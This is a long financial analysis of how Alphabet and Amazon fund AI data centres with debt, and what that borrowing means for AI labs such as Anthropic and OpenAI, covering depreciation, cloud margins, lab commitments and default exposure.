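EconoTimes reported that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces, where providers sell Claude to their own customers. Most of that money presumably comes from ordinary businesses that find it convenient to buy Claude through a cloud provider they already use, but it still passes through companies that own shares in Anthropic.

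Anthropic's direct sales in the half-year were about $8.5bn, compared with computing costs of about $9.0bn. It would therefore have covered almost its entire computing bill even without any revenue from its investors' marketplaces. Some of its direct customers are AI start-ups spending investors' money, so not all of this revenue reflects lasting demand, though most of those investors are not Google or Amazon.

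#### The providers' answer

Google's Sundar Pichai and Amazon's Andy Jassy have both said that their companies are short of capacity. Neither was replying directly to the charge of circular financing, but a shortage would weaken it. If other customers are waiting, Google and Amazon could soon rent them any server that Anthropic didn't take, and would have no need to pay a lab to use it.

That is a good answer for 2026 but less useful for 2030, because the providers don't know whether other customers would take the capacity that the labs have reserved for later years, or at what price. It also doesn't account for the paper gains. Google and Amazon may be selling computing at a fair price to a customer with real revenue while recording far larger profits from the rise in that customer's valuation.

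#### OpenAI

The charge fits OpenAI better, though the evidence is thinner. OpenAI's revenue was reportedly about $13bn in 2025, and it spent considerably more. Amazon's first investment of $15bn was larger than that revenue, and OpenAI's commitments to AWS average about $17bn a year. OpenAI has since grown and raised money from many other investors. But as long as it spends more than it earns, some of what it pays AWS has to come from investors, and Amazon is one of the largest.

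## Will the infrastructure earn enough to justify the borrowing?

The data centres that Alphabet and Amazon have already opened seem to earn enough to cover their cost, including interest. Earnings will have to rise much more to cover the cost of the ones they are building now, and how much more depends mainly on how many years the servers stay useful.

### What $100bn has to earn

Suppose a cloud provider borrows $100bn at 5% and spends $60bn on servers that last six years and $40bn on buildings that last twenty. Depreciation is $10bn a year on the servers and $2bn on the buildings, and interest in the first year is $5bn. The investment must therefore bring in $17bn that year, on top of the cost of electricity, staff and repairs, before shareholders earn anything.

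| Server life | Depreciation, $bn | First-year interest, $bn | Needed in the first year, $bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| Five years | 14 | 5 | 19 |
| Four years | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Three years | 22 | 5 | 27 |

Shortening the servers' life from six years to four adds as much cost as doubling the interest rate. The 5% rate is close to what Alphabet pays. The dollar notes it sold in early 2026 averaged 4.80%, and using that rate would lower the $17bn by only $0.2bn.

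The $17bn is slightly too high for later years, because interest falls as the provider repays the loan. The provider would need equal yearly payments of $15.0bn to recover the whole cost with 5% interest if the servers last six years, or $20.1bn if they last four. If shareholders supplied the money and wanted a 10% return, the provider would need $18.5bn a year with servers that last six years.

These calculations assume that a server earns as much in its last year as in its first. But the rent for a chip tends to fall when better chips appear. If the servers' earnings fell by 20% a year, the whole investment would have to earn $21.9bn in its first year to recover its cost at 5%. That is more than it would have to earn each year if the servers lasted only four years but their earnings stayed constant, so a server that runs for six years can still be a poor investment.

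### How long do servers last?

Alphabet itself used the four-year assumption until the end of 2022. It then raised the assumed life of its servers to six years, which cut its 2023 depreciation by about $3.9bn. Amazon moved from three years to six in steps between 2020 and 2024, but in 2025 it went back to five years for some equipment, citing the faster pace of AI development. It also retired some servers early, which cost it about $0.9bn in the last quarter of 2024.

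The twenty-year life used for buildings is a reasonable average. If the $40bn were split evenly between buildings and heavy equipment, and each were depreciated over the life Amazon uses for it, yearly depreciation would be about $2.2bn, close to the $2bn in the example.

Alphabet's accounts for the first half of 2026 are consistent with a six-year life for its servers. The technical infrastructure it had in service during the period had an average original cost of $225bn, about 60% of which was servers and network equipment. Depreciation on this equipment would be about $22.5bn a year over six years. Over four years it would be $33.8bn a year, more than the $27.2bn a year Alphabet was charging on all its property and equipment. A four-year life would therefore have lowered its operating income by about $11bn a year, or 7%.

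Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that AI chips last only two or three years. He estimated that the large technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176bn between 2026 and 2028. If he is right, the $100bn investment would need to earn at least $27bn in its first year.

The best reply to Burry is that companies still use much older chips. Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, said in 2025 that its seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were fully in use. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported the same year that a customer had renewed a large contract for Nvidia's H100 chips at a price within 5% of the original. Both companies have an interest in saying that chips last, but a renewed contract is better evidence than an accounting estimate.

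That evidence comes from a period of shortage, though. A chip can still work but not be worth running. Suppose a data centre has a fixed supply of electricity, and a new chip does three times as much computing per watt as an old one. The owner keeps the old chip only while new ones are hard to get, or while the data centre has electricity to spare.

In the *Item 1A Risk Factors* section of its annual report for 2025, Alphabet lists "expected technology advancements" among the things that could change its estimates of how long its assets last. A shorter estimate would lower reported profit, and Alphabet would have to buy replacements sooner.

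### Is Alphabet's growth fast enough?

At 17% of cost, each year's capital expenditure implies an amount that Alphabet's business must add to its yearly earnings, before depreciation and interest:

| Alphabet, $bn | Capital expenditure | Extra earnings needed, six-year servers | Extra earnings needed, four-year servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 91.4 | 15.5 | 20.1 |
| 2026, middle of forecast | 200 | 34 | 44 |
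| 2027, forecast | 300 | 51 | 66 |

Excluding the $3.5bn European fine that lowered the 2025 figure, Alphabet's operating income before depreciation was about $8.6bn higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That is about $34bn a year. If servers last six years, this is more than twice the increase that the 2025 spending required and just enough for the spending planned for 2026. The 2027 spending would require a yearly increase one and a half times as large, or nearly twice as large if servers last four years.

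The test is too strict about the part of the spending that replaces old servers, which only has to maintain earnings that Alphabet already has. But it is too lenient in counting all of the $34bn, because some of that comes from advertising growth that Alphabet would have had without so many new data centres. There is no good way to tell whether these errors cancel out.

Much of the equipment that Alphabet bought in 2026 was not yet running in September, so the earnings from it should arrive in 2027 and later. Weak results in 2027 would therefore not prove that the 2026 spending had failed, and strong results would mostly reflect decisions made in 2025 and 2026.

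### Cloud growth and margins

Cloud computing provides the best evidence that the spending is justified. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% from a year earlier in the third quarter, to $30.7bn. Its operating income rose from $3.6bn to $11.1bn, or from about 24% of revenue to 36.2%. Revenue had grown 82% in the second quarter, which Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, attributed to demand for AI infrastructure and AI products.

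AWS is larger and growing more slowly. Its revenue rose 39% to $46.0bn, with an operating margin of about 39%. Amazon expects growth above 40% in the next two years. At 40% a year, AWS would bring in about $90bn a quarter by late 2028, roughly what it earned in all of 2023.

AWS passes a similar test to Alphabet's, at least for its past spending. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS's operating income rose from $10.2bn in the second quarter of 2025 to $16.6bn a year later, equivalent to about $26bn a year. Amazon added $96.5bn of property and equipment to AWS in 2025. Interest on that amount at 5% would be $4.8bn a year, and if the servers lasted only four years, annual depreciation would be another $4.8bn higher than Amazon now charges. The increase in operating income, which is calculated after existing depreciation, would cover both.

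#### Depreciation still to come

The margins look better now than they will once the unfinished data centres open, because assets not yet in service carry no depreciation. Alphabet had spent $145.3bn on such assets by September. With the same mix of assets and useful lives as in the $100bn example, they will add about $17bn of depreciation a year. If Google Cloud had to bear all of that today with no extra revenue, its margin would fall from 36.2% to 22%.

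Alphabet is building the data centres to bring in revenue, much of which is already under contract. Rijo found that Alphabet's backlog rose from $519.5bn in June to $567.7bn by September. The part of the June backlog due to become revenue within two years averages about $130bn a year, compared with Google Cloud's current revenue of about $123bn a year. Google Cloud could therefore roughly maintain its present size for two years without signing another contract, if it delivers the computing on time and customers pay.

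The contracts in the backlog have to cover the new depreciation as well as existing costs, so maintaining the backlog's size won't be enough. Neither company publishes its margin on these contracts, and knowing it would settle much of this argument.

#### Costs outside the cloud margin

Google Cloud's margin also leaves out some of the cost of AI. Alphabet's two main divisions, Google Services and Google Cloud, together earned $50.3bn of operating income in the third quarter, but the whole company earned $40.6bn. The $9.7bn difference includes the cost of developing Alphabet's general AI models, as well as experimental businesses, corporate costs and probably some fines.

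Google Cloud sells access to those models, so it would be fair to charge it for part of their development, but not all, because Search, YouTube and the Gemini app use them too. Alphabet doesn't publish how much of the development is for Google Cloud. If Google Cloud bore half of the $9.7bn, its margin would be about 20%.

AWS's sales to AI labs avoid some of this problem. When Anthropic rents servers from Amazon, Anthropic pays to develop the model, and Amazon only has to earn back the cost of the computing.

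#### What happens when the shortage ends?

Capacity is so scarce that Google rents computing from other companies. *Alphabet postQ* (Kataria, 2026) reported in July that management expected this more expensive capacity to put pressure on margins. Google Cloud's margin nevertheless rose from 35.6% in the second quarter to 36.2% in the third. Alphabet's overall margin fell from 34.0% to 31.8%, though a $1.0bn charge for new European fines may explain up to 0.8 percentage points of the fall.

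A shortage of capacity is a good reason to build, but it also makes current margins a poor guide to later ones. Customers pay more when they have few alternatives, and every large cloud provider is now adding capacity, which could lower prices. Whether a server bought in 2027 pays off depends on prices between 2028 and 2033. Long contracts protect providers from part of a fall in prices, as long as customers can keep paying.

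That is a particular concern because a few AI labs account for so much of the backlog. If one lab failed because a competitor had taken its customers, the providers could rent the servers it had used to that competitor. But if businesses in general decided to spend less on AI, the providers might have no one to rent them to.

According to Kataria, Alphabet's managers said they would keep investing aggressively as long as projects met the company's return thresholds. They did not publish those thresholds, or the server life and prices they assume. Outsiders can check whether past investment has paid off, but they have to trust the company's forecasts for later investment.

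### Search has to keep paying

Google Services still earns three and a half times as much operating income as Google Cloud, so lenders are relying heavily on Search. Search revenue growth slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 17% in the second and 12% in the third. Gerut reported that analysts had expected 15% for the third quarter. The shortfall is about $1.7bn for the quarter and would be almost $7bn over a full year, more than the estimated yearly interest on all of Alphabet's notes.

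Search revenue also barely grew between the second quarter and the third, from $63.27bn to $63.35bn. A year earlier it had risen by about 4% between the same quarters. Rijo found that paid clicks, which are clicks on ads in Search and Google's other services, rose 8%, compared with 11% over the first nine months. The average price per click rose 4% in both periods, so the slowdown came from slower growth in clicks rather than from cheaper ads.

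AI may be part of the cause. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026) reports that Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, said AI Mode, which answers searches like a chatbot, earns less from advertising and had held back growth. Google didn't say by how much.

Pichai answered that the number of queries, including commercial ones, was growing at its fastest rate in five years. That is evidence against the fear that chatbots are taking Google's users. But Google is also answering many more questions while its advertising revenue grows more slowly, and AI answers generally need more computing than a list of links.

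Alphabet had also warned in July that Search would face a harder comparison in the third quarter, because growth had been strong a year before. The harder comparison can explain some of the slowdown from 17% to 12%, but not why revenue hardly rose from the previous quarter.

Google may find better ways to sell ads in AI Mode. If it doesn't, the new servers could still be worth buying to keep users who might otherwise leave for ChatGPT or Claude, even if each user brought in less money than before. Such spending protects existing profit without adding any, and it would fail the test in the table above even though Google might be worse off if it stopped.

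### A demand problem or a payment problem?

Alphabet's Class A shares fell 12.64% to close at $283.82 on 29 October 2026, the day after its third-quarter results. It was their largest one-day fall since the company went public 22 years earlier, according to Marketplace's *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today* (2026). Other technology shares also fell, and The National's *Tech stocks slide as Alphabet’s record plunge revives AI fears* (2026) linked the wider fall to new doubts about AI investments in general.

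The fall cut Alphabet's market value by nearly $500bn (Miller, 2026, *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout*). That was far more than the quarter's $9.1bn cash shortfall, or even a whole year of planned capital expenditure. Investors must have lowered their expectations for many years of profit, or decided that those profits were riskier.

Analysts disagreed about the reason. Luke Lango saw no problem with demand, but thought investors were punishing Alphabet for paying with shareholders' money instead of its own cash. David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, wrote that Google Cloud had done well and that "the problem is everything else". He worried mainly that AI was taking business away from Search. Dan Ives, an analyst at Yorkville Ives, thought the cloud results mattered more than weak Search growth.

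None of the three doubted the demand for AI computing. Lango and Wagner disagree about whether Alphabet's older business can keep funding the new one. The two explanations are hard to separate, because slower growth in Search leaves Alphabet with less cash, so it borrows more.

The timing gives Wagner's explanation some support. Investors had known since July that free cash flow was negative and that spending would rise again in 2027. Alphabet's shares also fell after the July results, but Kataria described only a dip. Slow Search growth was the most obvious new problem in October. But the larger cash shortfall was also new, and it is impossible to tell from a single day's share price how much each contributed to the fall.

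The fall in Alphabet's share price makes it somewhat harder to pay for the data centres. A new Class A share sold at $283.82 raises 20% less than the roughly $355 that investors paid in June. To raise $27bn, roughly what remained of its programme to sell shares gradually, Alphabet would have to issue about 95 million shares instead of 76 million. This makes borrowing relatively more attractive, but it does not improve the return on the data centres.

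### What official bodies have said about AI debt

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) was fairly calm about the AI boom in October 2025. Its chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, compared it with the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, when investors also paid high prices for shares in companies with a promising new technology, but he saw two important differences. AI-related investment had risen by less than 0.4% of American GDP since 2022, against 1.2% between 1995 and 2000. Companies were also paying for it mostly without debt, so a fall in share prices would hurt shareholders but was less likely to damage the wider financial system.

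Both differences have shrunk since then. Alphabet and Amazon alone plan to spend about $200bn more in 2026 than in 2025, which is roughly 0.6% of American GDP, although some of that money goes abroad and some isn't for AI. They also borrowed about $123bn in the first half of 2026. Gourinchas's reasoning still applies, but it is now less reassuring.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025 cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5tn over five years, with about half of the money coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. It warned that if AI companies' share prices fell sharply, lenders could lose money too, because the companies had become more closely tied to credit markets and to one another.

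Credit-rating agencies have so far worried more about weaker borrowers. S&P Global Ratings lowered its outlook on Oracle to negative in July 2025, as the company's spending on data centres pushed its free cash flow below zero. Oracle already had a much lower rating than Alphabet or Amazon.

In January 2026, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, reported in *Financing the AI boom* that private lenders were charging AI companies about the same interest rates as other borrowers, even though share prices implied extraordinary growth. They suggested that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating the profits.

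Alphabet and Amazon can pay the interest on their debt from their older businesses even if the new data centres earn very little, so their bondholders may lose nothing on an investment that turns out badly for shareholders. A developer with one data centre and one tenant has no such protection, and its lenders depend on the return from that building or on a backstop from a company like Alphabet.

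## What does continued borrowing mean for the finances of AI labs?

AI labs can use data centres that they couldn't have afforded, because companies with better credit borrow to build them. In return, the labs sign long contracts and have to keep paying even if their own customers leave. A modest rise in interest rates would cost the labs little, but a cut in those companies' spending would probably cost them more, because labs already pay high prices for computing at short notice.

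### What the labs gain

The biggest benefit to AI labs is that they can pay later, because the cloud provider pays for the servers at the start. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Anthropic had signed about $321.4bn of leases that hadn't started. Its own capital expenditure in the first half of the year was $482m.

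Labs can also benefit from the lower interest rates that stronger companies pay:

| Borrowing for AI infrastructure | Interest rate |
|---|---|
| Alphabet's dollar notes, early 2026 | 4.80% on average |
| Loan for Anthropic's TPUs, protected by Broadcom | 5.75% |
| TeraWulf's bonds, with rent partly guaranteed by Google | 7.75% |
| Loan for Anthropic's TPUs, unprotected | 8.5% |
| Notes that Anthropic can issue to Broadcom | 9% |

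Both TPU rates come from *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study of Anthropic by the research group Epoch AI. The lenders without Broadcom's promise are also repaid last, so the promise explains only part of the gap between 5.75% and 8.5%.

The earlier example had $60bn of servers that last six years and $40bn of buildings that last twenty. Paying for them in equal yearly instalments would cost $14.9bn a year at Alphabet's 4.8% and $17.4bn at 8.5%, so the provider's better credit saves $2.5bn a year.

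The lab gets that saving only if the provider passes it on. Suppose the same infrastructure costs $3bn a year to run. A provider earning AWS's average operating margin of 39% would charge about $24.6bn a year for it, while a lab that borrowed at 8.5% to build it would pay $20.4bn a year. Labs buy in bulk and presumably get better prices than the average customer, but a lab that can raise money still has a good reason to build some of its own infrastructure instead of renting all of it.

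### What the labs owe in return

Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations had reached $900.9bn by its filing of 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The company expects to pay $451.6bn of that before the end of 2030, including $70.7bn in the twelve months after September 2026. After those twelve months, payments would average about $117bn a year until the end of 2030. Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter was $67.8bn, so it would have to grow by almost three quarters to cover these payments alone.

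The total also leaves out some likely purchases. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) put these at another $150bn to $175bn.

Fixed computing bills have helped Anthropic so far. Zinner reported that computing costs had fallen to 55% of the company's revenue by the first half of 2026. Anthropic said this was because revenue had grown faster than the cost of capacity it had ordered in advance. If revenue fell, the same contracts would hurt the company because its bills would stay the same. Anthropic acknowledged this in its prospectus, writing, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

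Anthropic is trying to make its income more predictable too. Kahn reported that the company offers business customers lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. In June it had $10.8bn of contracted revenue, which was still tiny compared with its obligations.

### One percentage point on $100bn

If a provider borrows $100bn, a one-percentage-point rise in the interest rate adds $1bn to its interest payments in the first year. The extra interest shrinks as the provider repays the loan. If it repays in equal yearly payments, each payment rises by about $0.7bn, assuming the same mix of servers and buildings.

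| Interest rate | First-year interest, $bn | Equal yearly payment, $bn | Extra cost to Anthropic if passed on, $bn a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 15.0 | 0 |
| 6% | 6 | 15.7 | 1.2 |
| 7% | 7 | 16.4 | 2.4 |
| 8% | 8 | 17.1 | 3.7 |

The last column applies the same percentage increase to Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and Amazon, which average about $27.5bn a year. This is an upper limit, because part of each payment covers electricity, staff and the provider's profit, which interest rates don't affect much. Even at that limit, a rise of one percentage point in interest rates would cost Anthropic less than 2% of its current yearly revenue.

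Providers may not be able to pass on the cost of borrowing under contracts they have already signed. Rijo found that the published versions of Anthropic's supplier agreements black out many commercial terms, including prices per pod of chips, so outsiders can't check. But in new contracts, providers can set the price after they know what they will pay to borrow.

### Three cases

The outcomes in this table are inferences from how the contracts and loans work, not forecasts by the companies:

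| | Borrowing stays cheap | Borrowing costs rise | Providers cut spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing prices | Fall as data centres open | Rise a little on new contracts | Rise, especially at short notice |
| Access to capacity | Improves | Worsens where small developers do the building | Worsens, first for labs without contracts |
| New investment in labs | Continues | Slows | Limited mostly to existing promises |
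| Labs' need for their own capital | Lowest | Higher | Highest |

#### Borrowing stays cheap

On 12 August 2026, Epoch AI forecast that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in computing for frontier AI. Its main evidence was that lenders had supplied nearly $50bn for a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9bn a year.

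Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing for labs including Anthropic and OpenAI by 2028. Their first deal provides $34.5bn for a little over one gigawatt of TPUs. At that rate, the chips for 20 gigawatts would require nearly $700bn in financing. The first deal is good evidence that lenders will take this kind of risk, but it only weakly suggests that they will take twenty times as much.

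Cheap borrowing would also have drawbacks for a lab with long contracts. If new data centres pushed computing prices down by 30% and Anthropic's contracts fixed the old price, Anthropic would pay Google and Amazon about $8bn a year more than a newcomer would pay for the same capacity. Labs may also end up passing savings from cheaper computing on to their customers. Nolan reported that contract discounts and lower prices for new models reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600m.

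#### Borrowing costs rise

Higher rates would raise Alphabet's interest costs slowly, because most of its debt has fixed interest and long maturities. If it had to borrow $120.5bn in 2027, as in the earlier example, a rate one percentage point higher would cost it an extra $1.2bn a year, less than 1% of its current operating income. An increase of that size would give it little reason to abandon a data centre that customers are waiting to use.

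Higher interest rates would cause more trouble for smaller developers. TeraWulf, for example, might have trouble when its bonds fall due in 2030. If a developer hasn't yet borrowed, the agreed rent might no longer cover its interest, and construction would then be delayed or never start. A lab could therefore lose capacity even if Google and Amazon kept building.

Labs might also find it harder to sell shares, because lenders and shareholders often become cautious at the same time. OpenAI has already had trouble selling shares in 2026, even without a general credit squeeze.

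#### Providers cut spending

The best evidence on this case is Anthropic's statement that $5.0bn of short-term computing raised its costs in the third quarter of 2026. Nolan reported that, largely as a result, Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and the donation charges, fell from 19% to 15%. Four percentage points on $17.0bn of revenue is $0.7bn a quarter, or $2.7bn a year. A one-point rise in interest rates would add less than half that amount to Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and Amazon.

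A supplier can also quickly withdraw capacity that it provided at short notice. Anthropic's May 2026 agreements with SpaceX, which have the 90-day cancellation clause, cost it $1.25bn a month, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). If Anthropic counts these as short-term contracts, they would account for $3.75bn of the $5.0bn. SpaceX was training its own model, Grok 5, at one of the same sites, so it could use the chips itself.

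Google also has to divide scarce chips between its own models and its customers, and it evidently hasn't given them all to cloud customers. On the July earnings call, transcribed by AllMind, Sundar Pichai said the company was supply-constrained and had begun its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", for Gemini 4. Customers who pay to use Google's models were processing 22 billion tokens (pieces of text) a minute, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier.

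Anthropic warns investors about this conflict in its prospectus, saying that its suppliers compete with it and could "prioritize their own compute needs", according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The contracts should protect the capacity Anthropic has already reserved, but its next order would be more exposed to this risk.

Building less could also delay investment in the labs. If Amazon delivered computing capacity late, Anthropic might miss the milestones for Amazon's next payments and have to wait for the money.

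Alphabet's purchase commitments make a sudden halt in its spending unlikely before late 2027. The company could more plausibly order less for 2029, which would most affect labs that hadn't reserved capacity for that year.

### How labs are reducing their dependence

#### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company had priced them at $83, above the expected range, which valued it at $1.5tn, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The next day, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $91.6bn from the public offering before fees. It also sold $26.0bn of non-voting shares to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC.

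The $117.6bn total is nearly four times what Google and Amazon had invested in Anthropic since 2023. The company also held $131.9bn of cash and short-term investments in September, which brings its funds to about $250bn, or three and a half times the obligations due in the following year.

Anthropic still relied on its suppliers' money after the listing. More than a fifth of the new capital came from companies that sell it chips or computing, or make parts for them. Amazon wasn't one of the buyers. Google's purchase may reduce the further investment it has promised.

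#### OpenAI's unfinished round

OpenAI needs outside money more urgently and is finding it harder to get. It spent $34bn in 2025 against $13bn of revenue, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), which cites the Financial Times.

*OpenAI closing on $30B 'bridge' funding round* (Wheatley, October 2026) described a $30bn round meant to support OpenAI until it went public. OpenAI has since lowered its target to at most $20bn, and the valuation it wants from at least $1.4tn to $1.25tn, because investors showed less interest than it expected. It has also moved its planned listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

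*OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reported on 6 November that OpenAI had raised $11bn. On 2 December, *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (Radar Digital, 2026) still put the total at about $11bn, so the round seems to have barely grown in almost four weeks. The second article also reported that OpenAI's operating losses were nearly 24 times Anthropic's. If that compares the two companies' third quarters, OpenAI lost between $13bn and $14bn in three months, more than it has raised in this round.

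OpenAI's valuation of $1.25tn suggests that investors still have some confidence in it. But they seem to distinguish between labs that roughly cover their costs and those, like OpenAI, that don't. Labs in the second group would most need capital if providers cut back.

#### Borrowing against chips

Anthropic also gets computing through debt that its suppliers support. In the $34.5bn deal that Epoch AI studied, the money moves as follows:

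1. Investors lend to a company created only for this deal, AI XPV Platform.
2. That company buys Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives.
3. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the loans.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. It then covers what the protected lenders are still owed, up to $29bn.

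The lenders without Broadcom's protection put in $4.5bn. Their loans are the clearest sign of how much lenders trusted Anthropic's own promise to pay before its listing. In November, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reported that Broadcom was backing an even larger deal, which may include the first one.

The notes that Anthropic can use to pay Broadcom's chip rent are more expensive. They carry 9% interest, or 13% if issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", Rijo reported. With interest added to the debt every quarter, $1bn of notes would grow in five years to $1.56bn at 9%, or $1.90bn at 13%. Anthropic has about $250bn in hand, so it has little reason to use the notes now. It would need them most if it ran short of cash, when they would also be most expensive.

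#### Several suppliers, and its own data centres

Forlini reported that Anthropic has spent years on software that assigns its work to different types of chips, including Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and chips from Nvidia and AMD. This lets Anthropic move some work if one supplier raises prices or falls behind. It can't move everything, because every large supplier is short of capacity.

Anthropic's next step is Anthropic Direct, a programme of data centres for its own use alone. Other companies will find the sites and power and run the buildings, which Anthropic will rent. It expects to pay $125.2bn in rent over five years, before interest, and to replace its expensive short-term computing as the new sites open.

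At an earlier group of dedicated sites, Anthropic would depend less on Google's cloud business, but still on Google's chips and credit. Fluidstack is leasing these five data centres for Anthropic's use, with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity and about $15.2bn of construction debt. Google designed the TPUs that Anthropic has leased, and it guarantees part of Fluidstack's rent.

### What if a lab could not pay?

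Anthropic is unlikely to run out of money soon. Its $250bn would last until late 2030 if its revenue stopped growing, it bought only the computing it has already ordered, and its other costs stayed at about $22bn a year, their third-quarter rate without the donation charges. If its revenue also halved immediately, the money would last until about mid-2029. Both estimates are rough, and slightly pessimistic because some of the $22bn is pay in shares, not cash.

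If it did stop paying, the losses would spread through several contracts. Its two main cloud providers would be exposed in different ways:

| Exposure to Anthropic, $bn | Alphabet | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum computing payments | 121.3 until 2033 | 110.0 until 2036 |
| Shareholding at the $83 offer price, estimated | about 205 | about 220 |
| Older notes still owed | none known | 6.2 |
| Guarantees | part of its 48.0 of data-centre backstops | none known |

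The shareholdings are calculated from the percentages Anthropic projected before the listing. The loss on them would be by far the largest, but it would mostly reverse earlier paper gains.

If Anthropic stopped paying Fluidstack, Fluidstack might be unable to pay the owners of the buildings, in which case Google would have to pay cash under its backstops. Broadcom would also have to pay cash under its guarantee of the chip debt. If all $34.5bn of that debt were outstanding and the TPUs sold for half that amount, Broadcom would owe the protected lenders about $12.8bn and the unprotected lenders would lose all $4.5bn they were owed.

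Google might well be the best buyer for those TPUs, since it already uses TPUs for Search and Gemini. It could end up with the buildings it had guaranteed and the chips to fill them. Whether Google benefited would depend on demand at the time.

#### Could the provider rent the capacity to others?

Many Google Cloud customers would presumably use more computing capacity in 2026 if Google had it. Pichai said in July that existing customers were using over 50% more than they had committed to.

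The answer could be different in 2030 if weak demand leaves Alphabet with the excess capacity it has warned investors about. If Google could rent out Anthropic's capacity only at half price, it would lose about $8bn a year, or 5% of its current operating income. If it found no customers, it would lose about 10% of that income, minus what it saved on electricity.

Amazon's loss could be larger, because OpenAI has also reserved a lot of Amazon's capacity. The two labs' payments average about $28bn a year, so if Amazon had to rent all of that capacity to others at half price, it would lose about an eighth of its current operating income. Many of the servers use Trainium chips, so new customers would have to adapt their software. Amazon could use some of the capacity itself, but its AI products are smaller than Google's.

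A lab in trouble would probably ask for easier terms long before it defaulted. It might want later delivery, smaller minimum payments or another investment. Amazon, for example, could relax the conditions on the further money it has promised OpenAI. Google and Amazon would have an incentive to agree, since a default would reduce the value of their shares in the lab and leave them with unused servers. But they would then be lending or investing more to protect what they had already spent, possibly with borrowed money.
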